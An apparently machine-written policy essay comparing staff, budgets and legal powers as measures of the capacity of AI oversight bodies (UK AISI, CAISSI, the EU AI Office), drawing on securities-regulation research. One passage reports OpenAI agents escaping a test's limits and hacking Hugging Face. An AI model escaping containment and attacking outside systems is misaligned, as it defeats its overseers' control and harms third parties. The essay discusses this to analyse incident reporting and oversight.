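# Legal Authority and Headcount as Measures of Regulatory Capacity

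## What staff, budget and legal powers each measure

Regulatory capacity is a public body's ability to find out what firms are doing and, where necessary, make them do something else. People usually judge it either by counting the body's staff and money or by listing what the law allows it to do to a firm that refuses to cooperate. The two methods tend to give similar answers for an old regulator with thousands of employees and a long statute, and few people separate them, but they give different answers for the public bodies that now oversee artificial intelligence.

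The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has more capacity than the EU AI Office if capacity is measured by counting experts, but less if it is measured by legal powers. UK AISI, known until February 2025 as the AI Safety Institute, tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, such as how much help they give to a cyber attacker. It describes itself as a research organisation within a government department, with more than 100 technical staff and £66 million in funding per financial year. It cannot order a company to hand over anything. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models, the large models behind products such as chatbots. Since 2 August 2026 it has had the authority to demand documents, evaluate models, request access to them and seek fines of up to 3% of a company's global turnover. A few days before that date,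 its evaluation unit had 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

Headcount is the number of staff a body employs, in full-time equivalents where possible, so that two half-time employees count as one. Headcount and budget together make up a body's resources. Its legal powers are the things the law lets it do to a firm without the firm's consent. If a company chooses to let government scientists examine an unreleased model and can change its mind, the scientists have voluntary access but no legal power. An empowered regulator has at least some legal powers over the firms it oversees. An AI institute, such as UK AISI, tests and studies advanced AI but has no such powers. The American institute, part of the Commerce Department, is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), formerly CAISI and before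 that the US AI Safety Institute.

### The five legal powers

A power to license lets a body decide whether a firm may begin an activity or sell a product. The firm must apply, supply evidence and wait for a decision. For example, every commercial reactor in the US needs a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission before it may run. Without a licensing requirement, a firm can launch a product when it likes, and the authorities may not learn of it until then. Licensing also requires the firm to show that its product is acceptable, rather than requiring an official to show that it is not. Too few staff in a licensing office means delays for firms, whereas too few inspectors means that some sites go unvisited, which may benefit careless firms.

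A power to inspect lets officials enter premises, look at equipment and records, and test products on their own terms. Without it, the firm decides whether they come, what they see and how long they stay. Inspectors from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration can enter a workplace, and can get a warrant if the employer turns them away. In AI, officials would mostly be inspecting models. UK AISI says that it has access to leading models before release through close collaboration with the companies, and NIST (2026), the standards institute that houses CAISSI, describes a team there that manages "partnership agreements" with leading developers. Without an inspection power, an institute needs the developer's permission to test a model before release or to examine anything inside the company. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numerical parameters that make it run,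 anyone with enough computing power can test it without permission. NIST lists among CAISSI's publications an assessment of GLM-5.2, whose weights the Chinese company Z.ai published in June 2026.

A power to compel information lets a body demand documents, data or testimony, and makes refusal unlawful. Without it, a firm can decline, answer only part of the question, or reply too late for the answer to be useful. The US Securities and Exchange Commission issues subpoenas in its investigations and can ask a court to enforce them. Of the five powers, this one perhaps takes the least work to use but the most to use well, because one official can send a demand whose answer will occupy a team for months.

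A power to halt operations lets a body close a site, suspend an activity or take a product off the market. The US Federal Aviation Administration used such a power in March 2019, when it grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes. A firm that faces no such power can keep operating during a dispute, however bad its test results are. According to Westminster Brief, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds told the House of Commons on 20 May 2026 that UK AISI's analysis of models before release had not prevented the chatbot Grok from producing over 3 million sexualised images, and asked whether Britain should review its voluntary approach. If UK AISI's testers had found the fault, they could only have asked the company to wait. But testers checking whether a model helps with weapons or hacking may never come across a fault in image generation, and a power to halt would not help if nobody had found the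 fault.

The remaining power is to penalize, usually with a fine. Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined Meta €1.2 billion in 2023 for unlawfully transferring personal data to the United States. Where a body cannot penalize, a firm that breaks a rule or a promise risks only its reputation, its customers' goodwill and perhaps a lawsuit from someone else. American AI policy largely rests on such promises. The Associated Press reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (ABC News, 2026) that President Trump had asked leading AI companies in September for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, and that the administration had not explained how it would monitor them.

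A regulator's legal powers depend on one another. A demand for documents has little force if there is no penalty for refusing, and a power to fine is of little use to officials who have no way to find breaches. A list of a regulator's powers is therefore less informative than it seems unless the reader also knows which of them the regulator can use together.

### Inputs, formal powers and outputs

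People arguing about whether a regulator is strong often conflate its inputs (staff and money), its formal powers (those written in law) and its outputs (such as inspections done, orders issued and fines collected). The public wants results, such as fewer injuries or safer models, but these are hard to observe and even harder to attribute to a regulator. People therefore use inputs, powers or outputs as a sign of results, though any of the three can mislead.

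Input totals such as headcount are misleading because they don't show what staff do. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is a large agency that is unusually open about its staffing, and its *Food and Drug Administration Operating Plan for FY 2026* shows 18,219 full-time equivalents. Only about 4,100 of them work in the field outside the laboratories, and not all of those are inspectors. The plan also sets aside $116 million for food-safety inspections by state and local governments, up from $83 million the year before, but FDA's headcount excludes the people who carry out these inspections. CAISI's staff also do not spend all their time on model safety. NIST lists among the centre's tasks guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", which is not oversight of AI companies.

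Staff and budget do not always move together. The FDA's budget tables show headcount falling 11% between fiscal years 2025 and 2026, from 20,593 to an estimated 18,256, while the budget rose slightly, from $7.03 billion to $7.07 billion. Whether the agency's resources shrank or grew therefore depends on the measure. A raw headcount also doesn't account for how much the staff have to regulate. The FDA's staff must cover food, cosmetics, drugs, vaccines, medical devices, radiation-emitting products and tobacco, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Budget* (2026), whereas the 36 evaluators in Brussels deal with a small number of companies that build the most advanced models. Per firm, the evaluators may be less outnumbered than the headcount alone suggests, although each firm is very large and its products change every few months. Some resources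 appear in neither the headcount nor the annual budget. UK AISI, for example, has priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion, without which its testers could do much less.

A formal power is a permission, and a body may leave it unused for years because it lacks the staff, fears losing in court or answers to politicians who would rather it did nothing. Formal powers are therefore worth separating from exercised powers, which are those a body has actually used. Reading one body's statute can also understate what a government can do, because another office may hold the relevant power. The Ukrainian journalist Сизов (2026), in *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку*, recounted from American reports how the Commerce Department issued an export-control directive in June 2026 that in effect forced the AI company Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos and Fable models.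 The department lifted the restriction by the end of the month, after the Commerce Secretary said he was satisfied with Anthropic's security plans. CAISSI, the department's own centre for testing AI, did not play a central part. The US government could evidently take an AI model off the market in 2026, but that power lay in a different office from the one with the expertise to test models.

Outputs are closer to results, since they show that something happened, but the same number can have opposite explanations. If fines fall by half, firms may have started to obey the rules, or inspectors may have stopped enforcing them. A body under pressure to show activity can raise its inspection count by visiting small and easy sites. Outsiders also can't count outputs they can't see. The Associated Press found that CAISSI had stopped publishing its research, and that Congress had begun to ask why in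 August 2026. An outsider who counted reports would have seen the centre's output drop sharply, whether or not it was still testing in private.

### Four bodies compared

The table below compares UK AISI, CAISSI and the EU AI Office with the FDA, which is included to show what a mature regulator has. Most of the figures for the AI bodies require careful interpretation.

ABC News gives CAISSI's allocation as $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its UK counterpart, which is consistent with the £66 million on the UK institute's undated website. The British government announced an additional £120 million for the institute's testing, research and technical standards in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). This is a lump sum, so it would raise the yearly budget by about 60% if spread over three years but by less than 20% if spread over ten.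 The figure for the EU AI Office dates from autumn 2024, when the Centre for Future Generations' *The global AI safety institute network, explained* recorded €46.5 million in set-up money, which came out of existing budgets.

"Partial" in the table means that a body has the power over only some of the products it oversees, or has a weaker form of it. The entries for powers describe the law as of December 2026.

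| Body | Latest staff | Latest budget | License | Inspect | Compel information | Halt | Penalize |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | 100+ technical staff (undated) | £66m a year (undated); further £120m announced 24 Oct 2026 | No | No | No | No | No |
| CAISSI | "Tiny" (8 Nov 2026) | $10m a year (8 Nov 2026) | No | No | No | No | No |
| EU AI Office | 36 in the evaluation unit (28 July 2026) | €46.5m for set-up (autumn 2024) | No | Partial | Yes | Partial | Yes |
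| FDA | 18,256 full-time equivalents (estimate for 1 Oct 2025) | $7.07bn (fiscal year 2026, enacted) | Partial | Yes | Partial | Partial | Partial |

The staff column covers different parts of each organisation. The British figure leaves out the institute's policy, operations and strategy teams, and the EU figure leaves out every part of the AI Office except the unit that evaluates models. Comparing 100 with 36 is fair enough for people who test models, but not for the two organisations as a whole. The entry for CAISSI is an adjective, so it cannot be ranked against the numbers. The centre's staffing trend is a little clearer, since NIST's careers page showed in September 2026 that neither its Frontier Assessment team nor its Partnerships team was hiring.

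The EU's two partial entries reflect the wording of the AI Act. The Office can evaluate a model and require access to it, including through its source code, but the Act's provisions on general-purpose models give it no right to enter a company's offices. It can ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and the Commission can fine a company that does not comply. This falls just short of a power to halt, because a company willing to pay the fine could keep the model on sale while it fought the case. No company needs the Office's approval before it releases a model. Even so, the Centre for Future Generations identified the Office in 2024 as the only body in the international network of AI institutes with regulatory powers, and wondered whether a body that enforces rules against companies could also win their trust as a research partner.

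The FDA's row is perhaps more surprising, because four of its five entries are partial. The FDA must approve a new drug before anyone may sell it, but most foods need no such approval. It can demand many kinds of records and safety reports, but it has no general power of subpoena. It can order recalls of foods and medical devices, but not of most drugs, and it needs a court to impose many penalties. Counting the "Yes" entries would rank the EU AI Office above the FDA, which is absurd, because the power to keep a drug off the market until its maker has proved it safe and effective matters more than several of the other powers combined. The columns help show what a body can and cannot do, but counting them is a poor way to compare bodies overall.

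Legal power and headcount are less independent than separate columns in a table suggest, because legal power can help a regulator fund its staff. Industry fees provide $3.64 billion of the FDA's $7.07 billion budget, according to the Congressional Research Service, and the agency's budget tables show those fees supporting nearly half of its staff. The largest fee programme, for prescription drugs, began in 1992. The FDA already had the power to keep a new drug off the market until it finished its review, so drug companies had good reason to pay for reviewers. An AI institute has nothing comparable to offer companies in return for fees.

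More money alone would change only one column. FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to give the American centre a basis in statute, has said the centre likely needs close to $100 million a year. That is ten times its present allocation and roughly level with UK AISI's budget. The increase might well make the centre's tests much better, but it would not oblige any company to submit to them.

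Neglectedness means how little is already going into a problem. Funders use it to estimate how much good an extra pound or an extra career would do, on the assumption that early effort usually achieves more than later effort. The estimate depends on what counts as effort. Measured by budget, American testing of advanced AI is far more neglected than British testing, so a donor should look to Washington. If the measure is legal powers, the two countries' institutes are equally neglected, because both lack them, and the same donor might do better to pay for people who can draft a statute in either capital. Brussels has the powers but may be short of evaluators. The £120 million that the British government announced in October makes AI oversight less neglected by budget but does not change its legal powers.

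## The case for measuring capacity by staff and budget

The argument for ranking the UK institute above the EU AI Office because it employs more testers is stronger than it may seem. A legislature can grant a power in a single vote, at almost no cost, and take the credit. The people who would use that power have to be paid every year, with money that ministers must take from something else. A budget that stays large is therefore fairly good evidence that a government means to enforce its rules, whereas a long list of powers may show only that it wanted to appear willing to enforce them. Many countries, for instance, banned insider trading years before they prosecuted anyone for it.

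Staff also do most of the work that makes people call a regulator strong. They read the filings, notice when one looks odd, find out what happened and write it up well enough to survive in court. Jackson and Roe (2009), in *Public and Private Enforcement of Securities Laws*, suggest that a shortage of trained officials can also lead to worse rules, because a regulator without them may have to write simple, rigid ones and enforce them sporadically. Regulators also do much of their work without issuing formal orders. Jackson and Roe give the examples of administrative guidance in Japan and a regulator's raised eyebrow in England. Both depend on skilled officials whom firms take seriously, and neither would appear in a list of statutory powers.

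Supporters of this view argue that an outsider who could learn only one thing about a regulator should ask about its resources rather than its statute. They can still believe that legal powers matter. The best test comes from securities regulation, where researchers have tried both measures on many of the same countries and outcomes.

### Scoring regulators by their formal powers

Securities laws protect investors from people such as company insiders who hide bad news. In *What Works in Securities Laws?* (2006), the economists Rafael La Porta, Florencio Lopez-de-Silanes and Andrei Shleifer studied which parts of these laws were associated with larger stock markets across 49 countries. They distinguished private enforcement, in which companies must disclose facts and investors can sue if the disclosures are false or incomplete, from public enforcement, in which a government supervisor investigates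 and punishes violations.

To measure public enforcement, they scored each supervisor's formal position. Jackson and Roe describe the index as the plain average of five scores: one each for the supervisor's characteristics (chiefly its independence from the government), its power to write rules, its power to investigate, its power to issue orders, and the criminal penalties available. The index runs from 0, for a supervisor with none of these, to 1, for a supervisor with all of them. Jackson and Roe (2008) list each country's score in the draft of *Public and Private Enforcement of Securities Laws*. The United States scores 0.90, and the average country scores 0.52.

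The index is an imperfect measure of legal powers because it includes independence and rule-making, which are not powers over an unwilling firm, and omits licensing. Some of the scores are also hard to believe. The Philippines gets 0.83, Japan gets 0, and Britain gets 0.68 although London was one of the world's leading financial centres. Jackson and Roe object that the index gives more points to a specialised regulator, such as the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), than to a British-style one that also covers banks and insurers, although researchers disagree about which arrangement works better.

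La Porta and his co-authors found that strong disclosure rules, and rules that made it easier for investors to sue, were associated with larger markets. The index of public enforcement was a much weaker predictor overall. It helped to predict the value of a country's stock market and its number of initial public offerings (a company's first sale of shares to the public), with large estimated effects on both, but it did not predict the other outcomes. They concluded that public enforcement plays "a modest role at best" and that poor countries should not rely on it to get a stock market going. The World Bank gave governments much the same advice that year.

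Research on banks supported the same conclusion. In *Bank Regulation and Supervision: What Works Best?* (2004), James Barth, Gerard Caprio and Ross Levine surveyed supervisors in more than 100 countries and scored their formal powers, such as whether they could suspend a bank's dividends or replace its managers. Banks were not reliably larger, more efficient or more stable in countries whose supervisors had more power, but they tended to do better in countries that made them publish accurate information.

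A reader who distrusts government could take both results to mean that public enforcement achieves little. Someone who favours headcount would reply that the researchers had measured laws, not enforcement. The results fit either reading, because weak results for formal powers do not show that staffing matters. Telling the readings apart required a comparison that included staff and budgets alongside formal powers.

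### Counting staff and money instead

Jackson and Roe did this for securities regulators, and they admit they doubted the earlier conclusion from the start. They replaced the index with the number of staff overseeing securities markets per million inhabitants and the regulator's budget per billion dollars of gross domestic product (GDP). Most of their figures came from a directory of financial supervisors and describe 2005.

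Many countries have a single regulator for securities, banks and insurance, which made it hard to isolate the figures for securities. Jackson and Roe therefore built three samples. The basic sample, with staff figures for 30 countries and budgets for 26, contains only regulators that reported securities separately. The extended sample, with staff figures for 38 countries and budgets for 34, adds combined regulators whose annual reports allowed the securities figures to be separated out. The largest sample, with staff figures for 53 countries and budgets for 46, fills the remaining gaps by assuming that securities regulation takes the typical share of a combined regulator's resources. Jackson and Roe rely mainly on the extended sample, which does not use that assumption.

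The table below lists the formal scores and resource figures for eight countries. It uses the published numbers where available and the 2008 draft's numbers otherwise.

| Country | Formal powers index (0 to 1) | Securities staff per million people | Budget per $1bn of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.90 | 23.3 | $83,200 |
| Canada | 0.80 | 39.0 | $83,900 |
| France | 0.77 | 5.9 | $28,900 |
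| United Kingdom | 0.68 | 19.1 | $81,700 |
| India | 0.67 | 0.4 | not available |
| Netherlands | 0.47 | 23.5 | $138,800 |
| Spain | 0.33 | just over 8 | $29,900 |
| Japan | 0.00 | 4.6 | $17,000 |

France is Jackson and Roe's main example of a country whose regulator has strong legal powers but few resources. Its score for formal powers is more than a standard deviation (a measure of the typical spread between countries) above the average, but its regulator's budget was about a third of the average. The Netherlands has slightly below-average powers and well above-average resources, so it ranks below France by statute but above it by budget.

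They also contrast Canada with Spain, which had a comparable GDP but about a fifth as many securities staff per head. The contrast shows that countries differ a great deal in what they spend, but it is a weaker example because Canada also scores far higher than Spain on formal powers, so either measure would have put Canada ahead.

The method of scaling headcount also matters. India's staffing ratio of 0.4 per million people is nearly the lowest possible, but it still amounts to nearly 500 officials. Luxembourg, which tops the draft's list at 314 per million, had about 145. Luxembourg surely had more officials per resident investor, but it would be strange to conclude that its regulator could carry out more investigations than India's.

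Across all the countries, formal powers and resources mostly rose together, but weakly. The correlation between them was never above 0.5, on a scale where 1 means that two measures move in perfect step and 0 means that they are unrelated. Jackson and Roe also compared the 2006 index with a second index of formal enforcement, built by Simeon Djankov and colleagues, and found a correlation of -0.11 (-0.01 in the draft). This would mean that at least one index was bad if both measured the same thing, but it is not clear that they did. The second index records whether the law provides fines or prison for one particular kind of self-dealing by company insiders, and a country could easily punish that harshly while giving its securities regulator few powers. The near-zero correlation is a good reason not to treat either index as a general measure of enforcement, but a weaker reason to give up on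 measuring powers. Staff and budgets were more closely correlated with each other, at 0.71 in the draft's extended sample.

### The head-to-head comparison

Jackson and Roe then reran the 2006 analysis with both kinds of measure. They used regressions to estimate how market outcomes varied with each measure, holding constant national wealth, the efficiency of the courts and shareholders' legal rights. The outcomes were stock market value, trading volume, the number of domestic companies listed, and initial public offerings. For each outcome, they tried the formal index alone, staff or budget alone, and then the index together with one of the resource measures, to see which still predicted the outcome.

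Eight regressions tested the formal index alongside a resource measure, one for each combination of four outcomes and two resource measures. The resource measure was statistically significant in seven, meaning that a link at least that strong would arise by chance less than one time in ten if there were no real link. The index was significant in one. These counts were the same in the draft and the published paper. Without a resource measure in the regression, the index was significant for two of the four outcomes, including public offerings. When staff was added to the public offerings regression, the index was no longer significant and its estimated effect became slightly negative.

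The seven-to-one result is less decisive than it sounds, because the eight comparisons are closer to one test done in eight ways than to eight separate tests. Countries with many listed companies usually have valuable stock markets too, so the outcomes overlap, and the staff and budget figures describe the same regulators. The comparisons also cover only about thirty countries.

Jackson and Roe also tested resources against private enforcement by adding the disclosure and liability scores from the earlier work. Staff remained significant in 19 of 20 regressions and budget in all 20. Disclosure was often significant too, but the ease of suing was not, and in several regressions it was associated with smaller markets.

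The estimated effect is very large. Each extra $1,000 of budget per billion dollars of GDP was associated with a stock market larger by about 0.73 percentage points of GDP. The standard deviation of budgets was $108,600 per billion, and 0.73 × 108.6 is about 79 percentage points. Since the average market was worth about 80% of GDP, a budget one standard deviation higher was associated with a market almost twice the size. An equivalent increase in disclosure rules was associated with a market less than 20% larger. However, a few financial centres spend so much that they raise the standard deviation considerably. In the draft it was larger than the average budget, so an ordinary regulator would have to more than double its spending to increase its budget by one standard deviation.

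Those financial centres, Hong Kong, Luxembourg and Singapore, make the overall result less reliable because they have both huge markets and lavishly funded regulators. When Jackson and Roe used a method that reduces the influence of extreme cases, staff remained significant in only 8 of 20 regressions and budget in 11 of 20. With this method, resources were significant in 50% of the full regressions across all their samples, compared with 63% for disclosure. Nigeria was also an outlier. It reported spending about four times the share of GDP on securities regulation that the United States did, which Jackson and Roe thought might reflect a misplaced decimal point, corruption or jobs that involved no work. Dropping Nigeria made the results for resources stronger.

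### Whether the money causes the results

Large markets may produce large regulators, rather than the reverse. A country with a big financial industry has more to regulate, more fees to collect and more voters who own shares. One reader of the paper compared securities regulators to the clerks who register cars, because more driving leads to more clerks but hiring clerks does not cause more driving. Jackson and Roe answer that people might well drive less if cars had no number plates and many drivers had no insurance. They also point out that the US Congress cut the SEC's funding during the boom of the 1990s and raised it after the fraud at the energy company Enron came to light, so funding rose in response to a scandal rather than a booming market.

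This is a fair reply about the timing of changes within one country, but it does not explain the differences between countries. Even if Congress cut the SEC's budget in every boom, the United States would still employ more securities staff per head than Spain because its market is so large. Jackson and Roe expect that causes run in both directions, and they call the results of their attempt to isolate the effect of resources only suggestive. That attempt relied on larger economies needing proportionally fewer regulators, but the size of an economy may also affect its stock market directly. Jackson and Jeffery Zhang later conceded in *Public Enforcement of Securities Laws Is Effective* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024) that comparing many countries at one moment is a poor way to establish causes. They say newer work with better data shows that enforcement affects markets, although Jackson took one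 side in the debate he is reviewing.

Lohse, Pascalau and Thomann (2014), in *Public Enforcement of Securities Market Rules*, studied a single regulator over time instead of comparing countries. They collected the SEC's budgets and enforcement records from the late 1940s to 2010 and asked whether firms behaved better after the agency got more money. Their main measure of misbehaviour was the number of injunctions, the court orders that the SEC seeks against people who are breaking securities law or are about to.

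Budgets and misbehaviour affect each other, so Lohse and colleagues used vector autoregression, which does not require the researcher to decide in advance which is the cause. It predicts each series from the past values of both. Budgets are said to "Granger-cause" injunctions if past budgets and past injunctions together predict injunctions better than past injunctions alone. This does not prove causation in the everyday sense, because a scandal, for example, might both frighten firms into behaving and persuade Congress to spend more.

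After an unexpected increase in the SEC's budget, injunctions fell by 11% within five years and by 14% within ten. The number of investigations rose at first, which suggests that officials were looking harder and finding less to stop, rather than neglecting enforcement. The result also held when Lohse and colleagues added administrative proceedings, another way the SEC can act against a firm. This is probably better evidence that money matters than the comparison between countries, because it concerns how firms behave and follows changes over time. Experiments that randomly assign extra inspections to factories are even better at showing cause.

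### What the securities evidence leaves open

During the period that Lohse and colleagues studied, the SEC's budget varied a great deal, but it could always go to court for an injunction, its main power. Their results therefore show what more money does for a regulator that already has legal authority, but not what it would do for one without any.

The comparison between countries also doesn't test whether a large staff can make up for having no sanctions, because every regulator in it had some power over firms. Even in Japan, which scored 0, officials could inspect securities firms and suspend their business, which presumably made firms more willing to accept their informal guidance. Jackson and Roe argue that a well-funded agency with limited authority can "make good use of the sanctions that it has". That is plausible, but it applies only to agencies that have sanctions, and the AI institutes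 in London and Washington have none.

The size of a stock market is also an odd measure of a regulator's success. The reasoning is that people buy more shares when they trust the law to protect them, but a market can also grow during a bubble or while fraud goes undetected. Jackson and Roe found no consistent link between a regulator's resources and how efficient or stable the market was. Resources also did not predict whether share ownership was widely spread, which some economists regard as a sign that small investors feel safe. The equivalent measure for AI would be plainly wrong, because growth in the AI industry would not show that its regulator was preventing accidents or misuse.

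Jackson and Roe acknowledge weaknesses in counting staff and money. A government may fill a regulator with politicians' friends, or the staff may work on things other than enforcement. The US and British regulators had similar resources, but the Americans imposed many more formal penalties while the British put more effort into other kinds of supervision. A small regulator that chose its cases well and punished severely might also deter more wrongdoing than a large one. Jackson and Roe considered counting penalties instead, but many countries did not publish the data, and a low count would have been hard to interpret. They kept staff and budgets as a measure that was imperfect but better than the alternatives.

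The evidence supports a narrower conclusion than this section's opening claim. Among regulators that already have a reasonable set of powers, differences in resources seem to be more informative than differences in the 2006 index. This may be partly because the index was poor. It could also be because most of the regulators had enough power to do their work, but many lacked money.

### Applying the measure to AI

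Jackson and Roe's measure, budget relative to GDP, is easy to apply to the AI institutes. UK AISI's £66 million, in an economy of roughly £3 trillion, comes to about £22,000 per billion pounds of GDP, not far below the rate at which France funded its securities regulator in 2005. The American institute's $10 million, in an economy of about $30 trillion, comes to about $330 per billion dollars. Relative to GDP, Britain spends more than 60 times as much on its institute as the United States does, and the United States spent about 250 times as much on the SEC in 2005 as it now spends on its AI institute.

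These ratios show which government is trying harder, but not how much effort would be enough. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) tries to estimate that from the staffing of American regulators in other risky industries. For each industry, it counts the public employees who work on audits, which it defines broadly to include inspections, tests and monitoring. It divides that count by the industry's annual revenue in billions of dollars, then multiplies the result by 25, since it estimates the American generative AI industry's 2024 revenue at $25 billion.

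In aviation, for example, they counted 1,822 people at the Federal Aviation Administration and $63 billion of revenue. This gives about 29 officials per billion dollars, or 723 for an industry the size of AI, which they report as a range of 600 to 900. The table shows some of the other results and when officials can obtain information from the firms.

| Area of oversight | Public staff counted | Staff per $1bn of revenue | Scaled to a $25bn industry | Access to information |
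|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | 36 | 66.7 | 1,250–2,000 | On demand |
| Aviation | 1,822 | 28.9 | 600–900 | On demand |
| Cybersecurity of power grids | 11 | 13.6 | 250–400 | If officials suspect a problem |
| Medical devices | 1,207 | 6.5 | 100–200 | On demand |
| Credit ratings | 30 | 0.2 | Under 30 | Limited |
| Company accounts | 2 | Almost 0 | Under 30 | If officials suspect a problem |

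The counts range from almost nobody to 2,000 people, so the estimate for AI depends on which industry it resembles. Stein and colleagues argue that public bodies do more of the auditing themselves when the possible harm to outsiders is severe, the risks are poorly understood, the information is sensitive and claims are expensive to check. They also tend to do more when a few firms dominate the market. Where the stakes are lower and there are many firms, private auditors do most of the auditing and the government needs only a few people to oversee them, which is why the count for company accounts is so small. Stein and colleagues think advanced AI may be closer to aviation and nuclear power, in which case a jurisdiction the size of the United States or the EU would need hundreds of auditing staff.

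By that standard, both of the better-staffed AI bodies are small. The 36 evaluators in Brussels are about 5% of the aviation figure, and UK AISI's technical staff of just over 100 are about 14%. The shortfall would be larger today, because the target rises in proportion to the size of the AI industry, which has grown since 2024.

That proportional increase is one of the method's weaknesses. If a company doubles its revenue by selling the same model to twice as many customers, the model does not take twice as many people to test. Stein and colleagues acknowledge that the size of the industry need not match the demand for audits, and they call their figures a first, simplistic estimate. The inputs are rough too. They reached the aviation count partly by assuming that an office divided its staff equally among its main tasks. The nuclear figure rests on an estimated market of only $0.36 billion,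 so a difference of a few employees changes it a lot. At that market size, 36 staff would be 100 per billion dollars, not the 66.7 they list, which would raise the scaled figure to 2,500.

They also asked 11 people from AI companies, regulators, universities and non-profits how much work it takes to audit one model. The estimates for the next few years, if the risks prove serious, include four kinds of demanding test, such as attempts by weapons experts to get dangerous help from a model and studies of its effects on society. Each test would take 10 to 100 people one month. All four would take 40 to 400 person-months, or roughly 3 to 33 full-time staff for a year. A body that tested ten major models a year would therefore need roughly 33 to 333 people for these tests alone. The upper end fits the estimate of hundreds of staff, while the lower end is about what Brussels already has. The survey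 gives some support to the comparison with other industries, but it does not narrow the range much.

Stein and colleagues treat access to information as a separate requirement from staff and expertise. The aviation, nuclear and medical-device officials they counted can all demand information from the firms they oversee, so their staffing ratios describe regulators that do not have to ask permission. A body without that right might need more people to learn the same amount, or might be unable to learn it however many people it hired. Stein and colleagues recommend that governments guarantee access for public bodies and give them enough staff to use it. If UK AISI hired 600 more testers, it would roughly match the aviation figure, but the testers would still see only what each company agreed to show them.

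## The case for treating legal powers as the first test

Some people would object to comparing UK AISI's staffing with an aviation regulator's, because they think a body that cannot compel or stop anything is a different kind of body from a regulator, however many people it employs. The US Congress made this distinction for workplace safety in 1970, when a single Act created two agencies. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration enforces safety rules against employers. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health studies hazards and recommends rules, but it cannot penalize employers. Someone who wanted to know how closely the government polices American factories would count the inspectors but not the scientists.

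On this view, an outsider should first ask what a body can make an unwilling firm do, and then how many people it has to do it. A regulator with full powers but only ten inspectors is weak, and hiring ten more would make it stronger. An institute without legal powers could improve its research by hiring ten more scientists, but firms could still ignore it.

### From seeing a danger to removing it

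Suppose a company has trained a model that turns out to be very good at attacking the control systems of power stations. To deal with this, a public body has to learn of the danger, examine it, get the company to make changes, stop the model's use if the company won't, and punish the company if it broke a rule. The company can refuse at every step unless the law requires it to comply.

An AI company will usually learn of a danger from its models before anyone in government does. In July 2026, several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister to ask what reporting requirements covered such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). A body that can compel information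 can require prompt reports and penalise companies that fail to make them. Without that power, it hears about an incident when the company chooses to mention it or the victim complains. Extra testers may find the danger themselves, but only in models they can access.

Examining the danger requires access to the right model for long enough. *Safety first?* (2024), from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation that studies data and AI, cited reports that three of the four major developers had not given UK AISI the early access it had requested. Even when a company agreed, testers could usually only send the model prompts and read its answers, and could not see its training data. The company could also change the model after the tests, so that the government had not examined the version on sale. Access has improved since then, but the company still sets the terms. For example,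 Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, says in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), his transcript of a hearing with the prime minister, that Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence that an outside evaluator published about the company's use of AI to keep AI safe.

A regulator gets companies to make changes by using the five legal powers, for instance by attaching conditions to a license or threatening a fine, though requiring a change is not itself one of the five. An institute can recommend the same change, and the company will often make it, especially if it only involves blocking a few kinds of request. The company is most likely to refuse when the change is expensive, such as a three-month delay while a rival launches its own model. An institute could therefore have a good record of getting companies to fix faults and still fail when failure would do the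 most damage.

If the company will not change the model, someone else has to stop it. Kelly (2026) reports in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* that members of the House of Lords asked for emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems. The timing of such a power matters more for AI than for most products, because a regulator cannot recall a model the way it recalls a faulty car once thousands of people have copied the weights. A power to halt open-weight models therefore has to work before release.

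Punishment is the last step, but the prospect of it affects every earlier one, because a company that expects a large fine for hiding an incident or refusing access has a reason to cooperate.

The value of legal powers depends on how far companies cooperate without them, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose an institute's testers notice 80% of serious dangers, get enough access to confirm 90% of those, and persuade the company to fix 25% of those confirmed. The institute then removes 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.25, or 18%, of the dangers. Hiring enough people to notice 95% of them raises the total only to about 21%, while a legal power that raises the share companies fix from 25% to 75% raises it to 54%. But if companies already fixed 90% of confirmed dangers voluntarily, the institute would remove about 65% without any powers, and new powers could add at most 7 percentage points. The case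 for putting powers first therefore rests on the factual claim that companies refuse often enough, or in serious enough cases, for compulsion to matter.

Because a licensing power puts the burden of proof on the company, it also shifts most of these steps to the company. The company has to look for the danger and make the changes before it can sell anything, so the regulator does not have to find every fault itself.

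UK AISI has recently shown how much a body can do without legal powers. Byrne's transcript includes a letter that the institute sent to the prime minister on 29 November 2026, warning that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. The prime minister took the letter seriously enough to read parts of it aloud to MPs. The institute wrote to a politician because it had no power to give orders to companies, and the letter was probably the most forceful step open to it.

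### What two parliamentary committees found missing

In November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee applied much the same reasoning to Britain in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). It called the institute an internationally recognised centre of expertise but said that "AISI is not a regulator". It pointed out that companies that cooperate voluntarily may still withhold a new model until its release, leave an incident unreported, or do nothing when the government thinks a model is less safe than they do.

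The committee listed ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety. The table groups them by the step they affect, which is not how the committee arranged them.

| Step | What a firm can do if the body lacks the power | Gaps listed by the committee |
|---|---|---|
| Learn of the danger | Keep quiet about it | No mandatory incident reporting; no safety evidence before release; weak protection for whistleblowers |
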